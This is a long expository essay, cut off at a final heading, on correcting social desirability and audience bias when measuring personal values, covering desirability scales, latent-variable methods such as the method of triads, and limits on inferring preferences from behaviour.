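The best-known set of questions is the Marlowe–Crowne Social Desirability Scale from 1960, which has 33 statements that people mark true or false. According to *This Week's Citation Classic* (Crowne, 1983), the statements sound clearly good or bad and are probably untrue of most people. They include "I have never intensely disliked anyone" and an admission that one would sneak into a cinema without paying if nobody could see. People get a point for marking the first true and another for marking the second false. Researchers usually took a very high score to mean that someone was exaggerating.

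The psychologist Delroy Paulhus later built an inventory that separates two kinds of exaggeration. Paulhus and Vazire's *The Self-Report Method* describes impression management as conscious and self-deception as unconscious. The inventory has 20 statements for each, rated from 1 to 7, and only the most extreme favourable ratings earn a point. One impression management statement is "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught", and one self-deception statement is "My first impressions about people are always right". Self-deception doesn't need an audience, so it can affect even a diary.

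### Removing one score from another

To correct a value score, the analyst fits a line that predicts it from the desirability score and keeps the part that the line doesn't predict:

corrected value = value − b × (desirability − average desirability)

Here b is how much the value score rises, on average, with each extra point of desirability. Suppose b is 0.05 for benevolence and the average desirability score is 16. Two women both score 5.5 for benevolence, but one has a desirability score of 16 and the other has 26. The correction leaves the first woman's benevolence score at 5.5 and lowers the second's to 5.0.

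However, the second woman may have answered honestly. One Marlowe–Crowne statement reads "I never hesitate to go out of my way to help someone in trouble", and a very benevolent person might truthfully agree. Someone who values conformity might truthfully claim to obey every law. GESIS's *Social Desirability-Gamma Short Scale (KSE-G)* links one form of desirable responding to cooperativeness, warmth and dutifulness, which are close in meaning to benevolence and conformity. If people score high on desirability because they hold these values, the correction removes part of what the analyst wanted to measure.

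A simple model shows how much harm this can do:

self-report = value + exaggeration

desirability = a × value + exaggeration + noise

Suppose a self-report is the sum of a person's true value, exaggeration and noise. In an invented example where these three are unrelated and have variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 across people, the uncorrected self-report correlates with the true value at 0.71.

| How strongly the value affects the desirability score (a) | Correlation with the value after correction |
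|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.41 |

The correction helps only if the value affects the desirability score less than about a third as strongly as exaggeration does. This limit is higher when people vary more in how much they exaggerate. If exaggeration had four times the variance, and the value affected the score half as strongly as exaggeration did (*a* = 0.5), the correction would raise the correlation from 0.58 to 0.64 instead of lowering it.

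### Whether corrected scores are more accurate

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared 215 adults' descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by their husbands or wives. In most cases, the two agreed less after the self-descriptions were corrected for social desirability. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel distress, the correlation fell from .58 to .49. If the correction had removed exaggeration, the two descriptions should have agreed more closely.

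Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019), in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, object that spouses also exaggerate when they rate each other. In each of 70 couples, one partner rated themselves, the other rated that same person, and both filled in the Marlowe–Crowne social desirability scale about themselves. Partners with higher desirability scores rated their spouses more favourably, with correlations of .33 for conscientiousness and −.27 for neuroticism. If both partners exaggerate, their ratings agree partly because of that exaggeration, so even a correction that works would lower their agreement.

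This makes McCrae and Costa's result harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that the correction works. The sample was small, and conscientious people may tend to live with conscientious partners, which could produce similar correlations without any flattery. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues also point out that McCrae and Costa's volunteers answered anonymously and had nothing to gain, so the result may not apply to job applicants.

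Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style in Social Desirability Scales*, combined earlier data on self-reports, other people's ratings and performance to separate people's traits from the exaggeration peculiar to self-reports. Exaggeration went with worse performance and would partly hide the link between personality and performance. Desirability scales picked up some of this exaggeration, but their scores depended even more on conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness. This suggests that real scales belong in the lower rows of the table.

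A third test compared desirability scores with behaviour. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable*, gathered 41 samples totalling 8,980 people who had filled in a desirability scale and played economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. They reasoned that scores should correlate negatively with generosity if the scales measure exaggeration, and positively if they measure good character. The correlation was .04 overall, .07 in games with imaginary stakes and .02 when the choices had real consequences. Lanz and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the scales.

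Their evidence against the scales is weaker than it looks, because the prediction of a negative correlation holds only if exaggerators are less generous than other people. If exaggeration is unrelated to generosity, as in the model above, even a perfect measure of exaggeration would have zero correlation with generosity. A 2019 experiment by Müller and Moshagen, which Lanz and colleagues describe, is more informative. People with higher impression management scores showed a larger gap between what they gave in an imaginary game and what they gave in a real one, as exaggerators would. But they also cheated less on another task, so the score seems to reflect both exaggeration and honesty.

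Scores also depend on the situation. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, army officer trainees generally scored higher when applying to their programme than three years later. Those who scored high as applicants still tended to score high afterwards. Perinelli (2026) also found that people's rank order was very stable over time, and takes this as support for treating social desirability as a trait. But a lasting concern for one's image would be just as stable, so we can't tell from stability whether high scorers are virtuous or want to look good.

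A purer measure of exaggeration may not make the correction work. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) derived one from observations of behaviour. It predicted people's ratings of their own intelligence as well as their actual intelligence did, but controlling for it didn't make those ratings more accurate.

The main counterexample is a postal survey about donations. *Dealing with social desirability bias* (Lee and Sargeant, 2011) found that 65% of respondents overstated their giving, and reports that a desirability scale can remove a significant part of the error. The result may differ because the amount someone gave is a specific fact, whereas a personality score summarizes many things. Self-deception was also one of the main influences on exaggeration in the survey, perhaps because no interviewer was present to impress.

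Paulhus himself does not recommend the correction. He and Vazire write that it usually removes valid information, and that researchers have little reason to worry about social desirability when volunteers have nothing at stake.

### Whether desirability distorts questionnaires about values

In *Value priorities and social desirability* (1997), Schwartz and three colleagues gave the Marlowe–Crowne scale and a value survey to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. They reasoned that if high Marlowe–Crowne scores reflect real values, high scorers should care more about conformity, security, benevolence and tradition, which help people live in harmony, and less about hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, achievement and power. If high scorers are exaggerating, they should instead rate all values as more important, or match their ratings to what people around them consider important.

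Both samples fitted the first account. There was weak evidence that high scorers rated all values as more important, and no evidence that they copied the people around them. Higher ratings across all values should do little harm, because the usual scoring subtracts each person's average rating. Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, later found the same broad pattern for impression management but a different one for self-deception.

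The pattern doesn't rule out exaggeration, since someone trying to make a good impression might also overstate benevolence and understate power. The results for tradition and self-direction are stronger evidence against it. In a 2017 study by Dentale and colleagues, people rated self-direction as more important than tradition. Someone copying popular opinion in a group like that would also favor self-direction, but people with high desirability scores lean toward tradition.

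Fisher and Katz, who studied two national samples of American adults in 2000, accept that social desirability affects value scores but don't regard the effect as contamination. People have the most reason to exaggerate the values that their culture prizes, so a link with desirability can be a sign that a questionnaire does measure values. Fisher and Katz also treat the difference between a raw and a corrected score as a measure of how public or private a value is, with the raw score closer to the value a person endorses publicly and the corrected score closer to the one they hold privately. This interpretation requires the correction to remove only exaggeration.

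Some evidence does point to exaggeration. *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* describes an experiment in which 73 people filled in a short Portrait Values Questionnaire and took a computerised sorting test. The test measures, for example, whether people respond faster when "power" is paired with "important" than when it is paired with "unimportant", which makes it harder for them to manage the impression they give. People with higher impression management scores reported more benevolence and universalism on the questionnaire, and less power and achievement, but their sorting test results showed no clear difference. If they really held those values more strongly, we would expect the sorting test to show some sign of it, though a sample of 73 could easily miss a modest correlation.

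Overall, the evidence favours Schwartz's conclusion that social desirability scales reflect "much substance, some style". An audience correction is therefore most likely to go wrong on the values an analyst would most want to correct, such as benevolence. People can easily exaggerate their benevolence, but real benevolence may also lead them to give the answers that the scales treat as suspicious.

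### Reducing exaggeration while asking

Instead of correcting the answers afterwards, researchers can give people less reason to exaggerate in the first place. Paulhus and Vazire recommend this approach.

| Method | How it works | Score for each person? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody can link the answers to a name | Yes | Self-deception remains |
| Forced choice | People choose between statements that sound equally good | Yes | What sounds good depends on the audience |
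| Bogus pipeline | People believe that a machine can detect their lies | Yes | Researchers have to deceive them |
| Randomized response | A private coin toss tells people whether to answer truthfully or give a fixed answer | No | Some people find it confusing or suspicious |
| List experiment | People report only how many statements on a list are true of them | No | It needs a large sample |

Psychologists introduced the bogus pipeline in 1971, partly to find out whether white Americans had become less prejudiced or had only learned to hide their prejudice. They attached people to a machine that did nothing and told them it could reveal their true attitudes. A 1993 review found that the method reduced exaggeration, but Lanz and colleagues note that the deception conflicts with the profession's code of ethics.

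A list experiment doesn't require deception. Suppose researchers ask 500 people how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and ask another 500 the same question with "Getting ahead matters more to me than helping others" added to the list. If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second's is 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the extra statement. If only 10% agree when asked directly, about 20% are hiding their view.

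The researchers still don't know who those people are, because a woman who answers "three" might have agreed with any three of the five statements. The method is also imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question put to all 1,000 people.

### Correcting text with these methods

Nobody can change the conditions under which someone wrote an old post, so the methods in the table are useful mainly for a calibration sample. A list experiment among a platform's users could estimate how many hold a view. Comparing that figure with how many express the view would give an average gap for the group. Anonymous questionnaires could give individual scores, but the analyst would have to link them to each person's posts, which would make the promise of anonymity harder to believe.

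Over-correction is also a danger with text. An analyst might measure how much each writer is performing by counting expressions of gratitude, praise and moral approval, then remove that score from the estimate of benevolence. But kind people probably thank and praise others more, so the analyst would be treating their kindness as a performance.

Comparing what the same person writes for different audiences gives some protection against this mistake. If a woman is equally warm to everyone, there is no difference between audiences to correct for, even if she sounds saintly. The protection is incomplete because some values affect how much people adapt to their readers. Someone who values conformity may adapt more, and correcting for this could make them seem less conformist than they are.

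The amount of exaggeration found in questionnaires probably doesn't carry over to public writing. Much of the questionnaire evidence comes from volunteers with little to gain by exaggerating, while people posting under their own names may be writing for employers, relatives and friends. If they exaggerate much more, even an imperfect correction could help, as in the model with four times the variance. Analysts would have to test this separately for each value, against a measure that doesn't share the writers' exaggeration.

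## Combining several biased measures without a known truth

An unbiased measure of a person's values is hard to find. Donations depend on income, friends see only part of a person's life, and people flatter themselves in questionnaires. But several flawed measures can be informative together. If their errors have unrelated causes, whatever the measures agree on should come from the value itself.

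In this case, statisticians treat the value as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that they infer from several measures it influences. A measure's loading is the strength of its link to the latent variable.

### The three-measure formula

Suppose an analyst has three benevolence scores for each person, from public posts (P), private messages (M) and donations (D). She rescales the value and the scores so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and assumes that

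score = loading × value + error

A loading of 1 means that the measure is perfect, and 0 means that it is worthless. She also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the value and to one another. Two measures then correlate only because both reflect the value, so their correlation is the product of their loadings:

r12 = L1 × L2, r13 = L1 × L3, r23 = L2 × L3

Multiplying r12 by r13 gives L1² × L2 × L3. Dividing that by r23 leaves

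L1² = r12 × r13 / r23

The analyst can calculate everything on the right-hand side from the scores, without knowing how benevolent anyone really is. Suppose the correlations are 0.48 between posts and messages, 0.30 between posts and donations, and 0.40 between messages and donations.

| Measure | Squared loading | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 0.48 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Private messages | 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64 | 0.8 |
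| Donations | 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.25 | 0.5 |

She can now combine the three scores into one estimate for each person, giving the most weight to the messages. The formula shows how well each measure ranks people, but it doesn't show how much the posts exaggerate on average.

### When two measures share a bias

The weak point is the assumption that the errors are unrelated. Some people want to look kind to everyone, so they exaggerate their kindness in both posts and messages. This is a shared bias, an error that affects two or more measures in the same direction. Suppose it raises the correlation between posts and messages from 0.48 to 0.60 and changes nothing else.

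| Measure | True loading | Loading from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Private messages | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Donations | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Both text measures now look better than they are, and donations look worse. An analyst might even drop the donations, although they are the only measure without the bias.

The wrong loadings make the combined estimate only slightly less accurate, and their main harm is to make the analyst overconfident. The estimate still predicts 68% of the variation in people's values, compared with 70% for the best possible weights, but the analyst will believe that it predicts 84%.

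The three correlations can't be used to detect the mistake, because there are also three unknown loadings, and the wrong loadings reproduce the correlations exactly (for example, 0.67 × 0.89 is 0.60). The only possible sign of a problem is a loading above 1, which can't be right. In this example, that would happen only if the correlation between posts and messages exceeded 0.75.

Nutrition researchers call the formula the method of triads and often apply it to a food questionnaire, an interview about what someone ate in the past 24 hours, and a chemical marker in blood or urine. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* found the method in 10 of 126 studies and warns that loadings can exceed 1, by chance or because the errors are related. The questionnaire and the interview are both self-reports, so someone who leaves out snacks in one will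 probably leave them out in the other.

Geelen, Souverein and colleagues (2015) estimated how much this matters, using urine samples from 117 Dutch adults as a more trustworthy measure of protein and potassium. Judged against the urine samples alone, the questionnaire had a squared loading of 0.25 for protein and 0.21 for potassium. Adding the interviews and using the method of triads raised these figures to 0.42 and 0.39. The sample was too small to give exact figures, but Kipnis, Subar and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of dietary measurement error*, also found that using interviews as the standard made the questionnaire look much more accurate than it was, in a study of 484 American volunteers. An analyst who checks someone's posts against a questionnaire by the same person may similarly overestimate the posts' accuracy.

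### What a fourth measure adds

Suppose the analyst also asks a friend of each person to rate their benevolence (F), and that these ratings have a loading of 0.7. Their correlations with posts, messages and donations are then 0.42, 0.56 and 0.35. Four measures give six correlations but only four unknown loadings, so the analyst can use the extra correlations to test whether the errors are unrelated. If they are, three products of correlations must be equal, because each is the product of all four loadings.

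| Product | No shared bias | Posts and messages share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| PM × DF | 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.210 |
| PD × MF | 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168 | 0.168 |
| PF × MD | 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168 | 0.168 |

The mismatch shows that some of the errors are related, but not which ones. Posts and messages may share a bias, or donations and friends' ratings may, because people tell their friends what they give. The loading for posts is 0.6 on one explanation and 0.67 on the other, and both fit all six correlations exactly, so the analyst has to choose using what she knows about how the measures work. If a bias affects all four measures in proportion to their loadings, the products stay equal and the test can't detect it.

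The test also requires a large sample. The analyst would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias in this example. With 200 people, the chance is less than one in four. Nutrition researchers who extended the method of triads to use two chemical markers recommended samples of 2,000 to 3,000.

### Several traits and several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a broader check. They pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it, and that one trait or one method is not enough to separate the two. In their design, researchers measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. They then check four things:

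1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should be clearly correlated.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researchers use.

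Few of the data sets that Campbell and Fiske collected did well. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of four traits, including courtesy and honesty, correlated with one another at .63 to .78. But their ratings of each trait correlated at only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same trait, partly because the test was unreliable. In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership. Only one of 11 kinds of behaviour passed the second check, and none passed the third.

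Another of their examples shows how a single correlation can mislead. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated at .64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interviews barely agreed with a checklist about the same people. For attitudes to the boss, the correlation between the two methods was −.10.

The fourth check should be especially useful for values, because Schwartz's circle predicts how they relate to each other. For example, people who care more about benevolence should tend to care less about power. If private messages show this pattern and public posts don't, the audience has probably affected the posts.

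The design can also give a rough estimate of a shared bias. Suppose benevolence scores from posts correlate at 0.12 with stimulation scores from messages, although the two values are unrelated in the population. The 0.12 must then come from something the two kinds of text share. Subtracting it from the inflated correlation of 0.60 gives the correct 0.48.

This works only if the bias affects both values equally, but an audience that admires kindness may not care about thrill-seeking. The analyst could use another admired value instead, such as universalism, but people who care about universalism tend to care about benevolence too, so she couldn't attribute the correlation to bias. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could perhaps hope only for "relative validity" in practice, meaning evidence that two measures share something specific to the trait beyond what their methods share.

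### What other people see

The psychologists Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly applied similar reasoning to ratings of personality. Their trait-reputation-identity model, published in 2016, needs a self-rating and ratings by at least two people who know the person. Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations*, describe its parts:

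- The trait is what the person and the others agree on.
- Identity is what only the person sees in themselves.
- Reputation is what the others agree on but the person doesn't see.
- Each observer also has a view that nobody else shares.

Suppose two friends' ratings of people's kindness correlate at 0.50, and each friend's ratings correlate with those people's self-ratings at 0.35. If the trait affects all the ratings equally, it accounts for 35% of the variation in a friend's ratings. Reputation accounts for another 15%, and the rest is that friend's own opinion and noise.

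The trait looks like a good target for an audience correction because self-flattery should end up in identity, and much of the show someone puts on for others should end up in reputation. But the evidence doesn't show that the trait is always the most informative part. Connelly, McAbee and colleagues (2022), in *A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance*, studied 422 cadets at a South Korean military academy and found that reputation generally predicted their performance best, while identity mostly didn't predict it. By Wihler and colleagues' count, reputation was related to performance in 13 of 20 comparisons and the trait in 4.

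Wihler and colleagues' own results were more favorable to the trait. They asked 571 employees to rate their own personality and job performance, and asked two co-workers of each employee to rate the same things. They matched each of the five broad traits to a relevant kind of performance, and all five predicted the performance they were matched to. However, the same three people rated both an employee's personality and performance, so a mistaken impression that all three shared could have affected both sets of ratings.

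*What is the moral person like?* (Pringle, Sun and Carlson, 2024), the study closest to values, applied the model to the moral character of 458 people. Those whom everyone agreed were moral gave more in a laboratory donation game and were more respected. Those who rated themselves as more moral than others rated them were more likely to endorse moral principles. An analyst who keeps only the shared part of the ratings may therefore discard some of what people sincerely believe along with their self-flattery.

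*What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity?* (Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why. In two samples totalling 1,142 people and 3,049 informants, people and their informants agreed more about feelings and visible behaviour, such as yelling at people. People's unique views of themselves were mostly about their thoughts and other things that are hard to observe. Many values are also hard to observe. Wiedenroth adds, in the European Journal of Personality's *Interview with Anne Wiedenroth*, that very few of the questions were mainly about desires, which are probably the closest thing to values in a personality questionnaire.

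Agreement among friends can also be misleading. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) show that raters can agree closely even when the questions reflect nothing real about the person. If all her friends like her, they may all call her generous, whether or not she is. The statistical model is a concern too, because it belongs to a flexible family called bifactor models. Petras found in simulations that different versions of these models can fit the same data equally well, so even basic conclusions may depend on which version a researcher chooses.

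### Combining yes-or-no judgments

Loadings suit scores on a scale, but many projects use categories, such as whether someone cares about the environment. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for categories in 1979, using the example of several anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. The method estimates the right answer for each case together with how often each judge, whether a person or a program, makes each kind of mistake.

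1. Take the majority vote for each person as a provisional answer.
2. Calculate how often each judge gives each label to the people in each provisional group.
3. Put these rates into Bayes' rule to get the probability that each person belongs to each group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose that half of the people care about the environment and the method settles on these invented rates:

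| Judge | Says "cares" about people who do | Says "cares" about people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Program reading public posts | 90% | 60% |
| Program reading private messages | 90% | 10% |
| Friend | 70% | 30% |

If a woman's posts and her friend suggest that she cares but her messages suggest that she doesn't, a majority vote would classify her as caring. Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 0.28 that she cares, because the program that reads posts labels most people as caring anyway. Estimating each kind of mistake separately helps when correcting for audience, because an approving audience mainly produces false signs of caring.

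Three judges are again too few for a test. Their answers form eight possible patterns, which give seven independent percentages, and the method has to estimate seven unknowns from them: two rates for each judge and the share of people who care. Four judges are enough for a test because they give 15 percentages for nine unknowns. The analyst also has to assume that the judges are generally better than guessing, because the answers would fit equally well if the two groups were swapped.

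The method assumes that judges make mistakes independently once the right answer is fixed. This assumption is especially risky when the judges are language models reading the same text. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and all three output "cares". If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the person cares is over 98%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 80%, the same as with one model.

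### Estimating a bias from proxies

None of these methods measures how large a bias is on average. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to do that without any correct measurements. Their main example is the damage that American counties report after disasters, which depends partly on how well each county collects data. Satellite images provide proxies, such as how much built-up land turned into water, that reflect the disaster but not how well the county collects data.

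The model of the bias is simple:

reported outcome = true outcome + α × A

Here A is 1 if the bias is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is its size. The method uses two neural networks that each summarize data in a few hidden numbers. The first summarizes the information from the proxies about the real situation, without using the reported outcome. The researchers then freeze that summary and use the second network to capture whatever else is needed to explain the reports, which they take to be the bias. Finally, they match each case that seems biased with similar cases that don't, and average the differences in the reported outcomes.

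To adapt this to writing, an analyst could use benevolence scores from public posts as the reported outcome, with anonymous donations and time-use records as proxies. If people who write for an approving audience score 0.6 higher than people with similar records who don't, she would estimate the bias at 0.6.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on data from two real experiments, to which they added a bias of known size. The table shows the range of average estimates across settings.

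| True bias | Simulated data | Job training experiment | Health insurance experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7–1.3 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.7–1.9 |
| 5 | 3.6–4.8 | 3.3–3.8 | 4.3–4.4 |
| 10 | 7.6–9.2 | 6.5–7.6 | 7.5–7.8 |

The method distinguishes small biases from large ones, but it underestimates the large ones and, in the data from real experiments, overestimates the small ones. The paper calls the health insurance results accurate, which seems too favorable because the method estimated a bias of 10 as less than 8. The alternatives were mostly worse, although for a bias of 10 in the job training data, a simpler method that used only background facts came closer, with an estimate of 12.0. Nobody knows the true bias in the disaster reports, so those results can't show whether the method works.

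The method depends on the proxies being unaffected by the bias, which can't be confirmed from the data. Suppose people who write for an approving audience also donate more when others can see it, which makes them look 0.3 points more benevolent. The method then matches a woman whose true score is 4.0 with people at 4.3. Her posts score 4.6 and theirs score 4.3, so the estimated bias is 0.3 when the true bias is 0.6.

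The tests also assumed that the bias is the same size in everyone who has it, so at best the method would give an average correction across writers.

### Which measures have separate errors

All these methods need measures that go wrong for different reasons. Using different kinds of data doesn't guarantee this.

| Pair of measures | Likely source of shared error | Plausibly separate? |
|---|---|---|
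| Two models scoring the same posts | Same text, similar training | No |
| Public posts and private messages | Writing style, image concern, the scoring program | No |
| Posts and a questionnaire | The writer's flattering view of themselves | Only partly |
| Posts and ratings by a follower | The follower has read the posts | No |
| Posts and public donations | Image concern | No |
| Posts and ratings by someone who doesn't read them | What the person tells everyone | Mostly |
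| Posts and anonymous donations | Income, if it also affects what people write about | Mostly |

These are judgments about how the measures work, not findings. The same reasoning applies to private messages, where the informant should be someone other than the recipient. *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* describes a similar rule for studying adolescents' mental health, where researchers choose informants who know the young person from different settings, such as parents and teachers. For an adult, a sister and a colleague would probably be better than two friends from the same group chat.

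A reasonable set of four measures would be public posts, a questionnaire, anonymous donations, and ratings by a colleague who doesn't read the posts. The posts and the questionnaire are the most likely pair to share a bias, so the analyst can include a shared bias for that pair in the model. The model then has five unknowns and six correlations to estimate them from, which leaves one check on the other assumptions. No published study of values inferred from text appears to have collected all four measures from the same people.

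The more independent measures may also be the weaker ones, because some values are only loosely related to what people do, as the research on behaviour found. Suppose donations had a loading of 0.15 instead of 0.5. Their correlations with posts and messages would then be 0.09 and 0.12, and the formula would still give the correct loading for messages, 0.8. But in a sample of 500 people, the correlation between posts and donations could easily come out at 0.05, which would give messages an impossible loading of 1.07. An analyst who expects a weak link could first combine several records, such as a year of anonymous gifts and hours of volunteering, into one stronger measure.

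## What the data alone cannot settle

An analyst without a perfect measure can combine several flawed ones, but only by assuming that some of their errors are unrelated. Every correction for the audience needs some assumption like this, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the need.

### Moving the zero point

Suppose a person's benevolence score in a given setting is

score = v + a × m

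Here v is her sincere value, a is the pressure that the setting's audience puts on everyone, and m is her own image concern. Now add the same number k to the pressure in every setting, and subtract k × m from each person's value:

(v − k × m) + (a + k) × m = v + a × m

Every score stays the same, so no amount of text can show which k is right.

For example, a woman scores 3 in her diary, 4 in messages to friends and 5 in public posts, while a man scores 4 in all three. If her image concern is 1 and his is 0, each row of the table fits all six scores exactly.

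| Setting treated as free of pressure | Pressure in diary, messages, posts | Her value | His value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Messages to friends | −1, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Public posts | −2, −1, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| None of them | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 |

Negative pressure means that a setting makes people look less kind than they are, as friends who enjoy rudeness might. He is more benevolent than she is in the first row, they are equal in the second, and she is more benevolent in the third.

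The scores do show that, in every row, she gains a point each time the audience widens and he gains nothing. His estimate is also the same in every row, because k × m is zero for someone who writes the same way to everybody. The choice of row matters most for people who adapt a lot, who also most need a correction.

In the first three rows, the corrected value is the person's score in the setting that the analyst has declared free of pressure. Choosing the diary as that setting makes the values expressed there the target of the estimate, but doesn't show that they are the person's sincere values. The analyst has to justify that target by what the estimate is for.

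Test designers have the same problem when they ask whether a question is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five questions, where one group's advantages are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who wrongly assumes the fifth question is neutral will estimate the advantages as −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's average ability as 0.8 higher than it is. Both versions predict the same answers, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the data.

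One alternative is to assume that most questions are neutral and choose the shift that makes the advantages as small as possible overall. This gives the right answer here because the median advantage is 0. But as Wallin and Huang point out, this method replaces one assumption with another. The new assumption also seems less plausible for audiences than for test questions, since every setting in which a person writes may involve some pressure.

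*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) cites a proof that, in a model of this kind with at least three questions and very large groups, only the shift is left undetermined. Knowing that one question is neutral is then enough to determine everything else. Similarly, in the audience formula, one setting known to be free of pressure would determine everyone's value.

### Why simplicity does not help

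The formula assumes pressure affects everyone in the same simple way. Without that assumption, far more explanations fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of what a person wants and a "planner", meaning all the reasoning, habits and biases that turn wants into actions. They suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

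Their poker example shows how the same act can fit opposite preferences. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

The general argument has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour comes from their wants and their planner.
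2. If the planner can be anything, every possible set of wants fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the wants and produces that behaviour anyway.
3. Some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or wants only to do whatever they in fact do.
4. A sensible explanation is more complex, because it has to specify each bias and how strong it is.
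5. An observer who prefers the simplest explanation will therefore probably choose a wrong one.

The second step is a theorem with a one-line proof, and the third holds for any reasonable way of measuring simplicity. The fourth step is the weakest, a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with mostly qualitative arguments. They show that a sensible explanation would be long, but for the argument to work, it must also be longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. That description might itself include the person's real wants and biases, since these helped produce the behaviour. The same reasoning also seems to count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. Yet a preference for simple laws has served physicists well.

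Even if the fourth step fails, it is hard to rule out the wrong explanation that the person wants the opposite of everything they really want and always does what serves those opposite wants worst. This explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its description is only slightly longer than that of the correct one. A difference that small can depend on the language the observer uses to write the descriptions.

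The ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but a lot to someone acting on another person's behalf. A program that helped Alice take Bob's money might be doing the opposite of what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if nothing is known about a person's wants, whatever a program does for them could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

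Reading what people say about themselves doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong (2020) observes in *Learning human preferences* that an algorithm can treat all such writing as "speech acts", like the words of a dishonest politician, and predict it as behaviour without believing it. A diary entry that reads "I only praise my boss to keep my job" helps an analyst only if she already assumes that diary entries tend to be honest.

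### How far modest assumptions go

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Hardly anyone would suggest, for example, that a nurse wants the opposite of everything she works for. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

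*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives some examples, including that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that moral values matter more than tastes. The paper describes writing out a full list by hand as prohibitively complex.

Armstrong describes an optimistic case and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic case, an algorithm learns roughly what "preference" and "bias" mean from a few labelled examples, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain, and the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond its examples. Today's language models were trained on such papers and novels and can discuss motives fluently, which somewhat favours the optimistic case. But a model that has learned how people usually interpret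 one another will also have learned their mistakes, such as assuming that the traits they approve of in someone are that person's "true self".

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They then trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned. Their method assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that its planning is close to optimal or that the researchers know what it wants in some tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. Better networks might change that, so the result is only weak evidence against the assumptions.

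An audience correction would need similar assumptions. A writer would have to adapt to similar audiences in similar ways and mean most of what she writes, or else researchers would need to know some writers' values already. Those writers would form a calibration sample, which again raises the question of how anyone knows their values.

A different kind of data sometimes helps when more data of the same kind doesn't. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies people choosing the better of two chatbot answers. An even split could mean that the answers are equally good or that few people noticed an important difference. Xing proves that neither more votes nor a larger model can show which explanation is right without further assumptions. But in an experiment where 25 people compared the angles of bars, the time they took gave some information about the size of the difference, while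 a single choice gave almost none. Records of how long people hesitate before posting might also help, although a person may hesitate because she fears her readers or because she hasn't made up her mind.

### When there is no settled value

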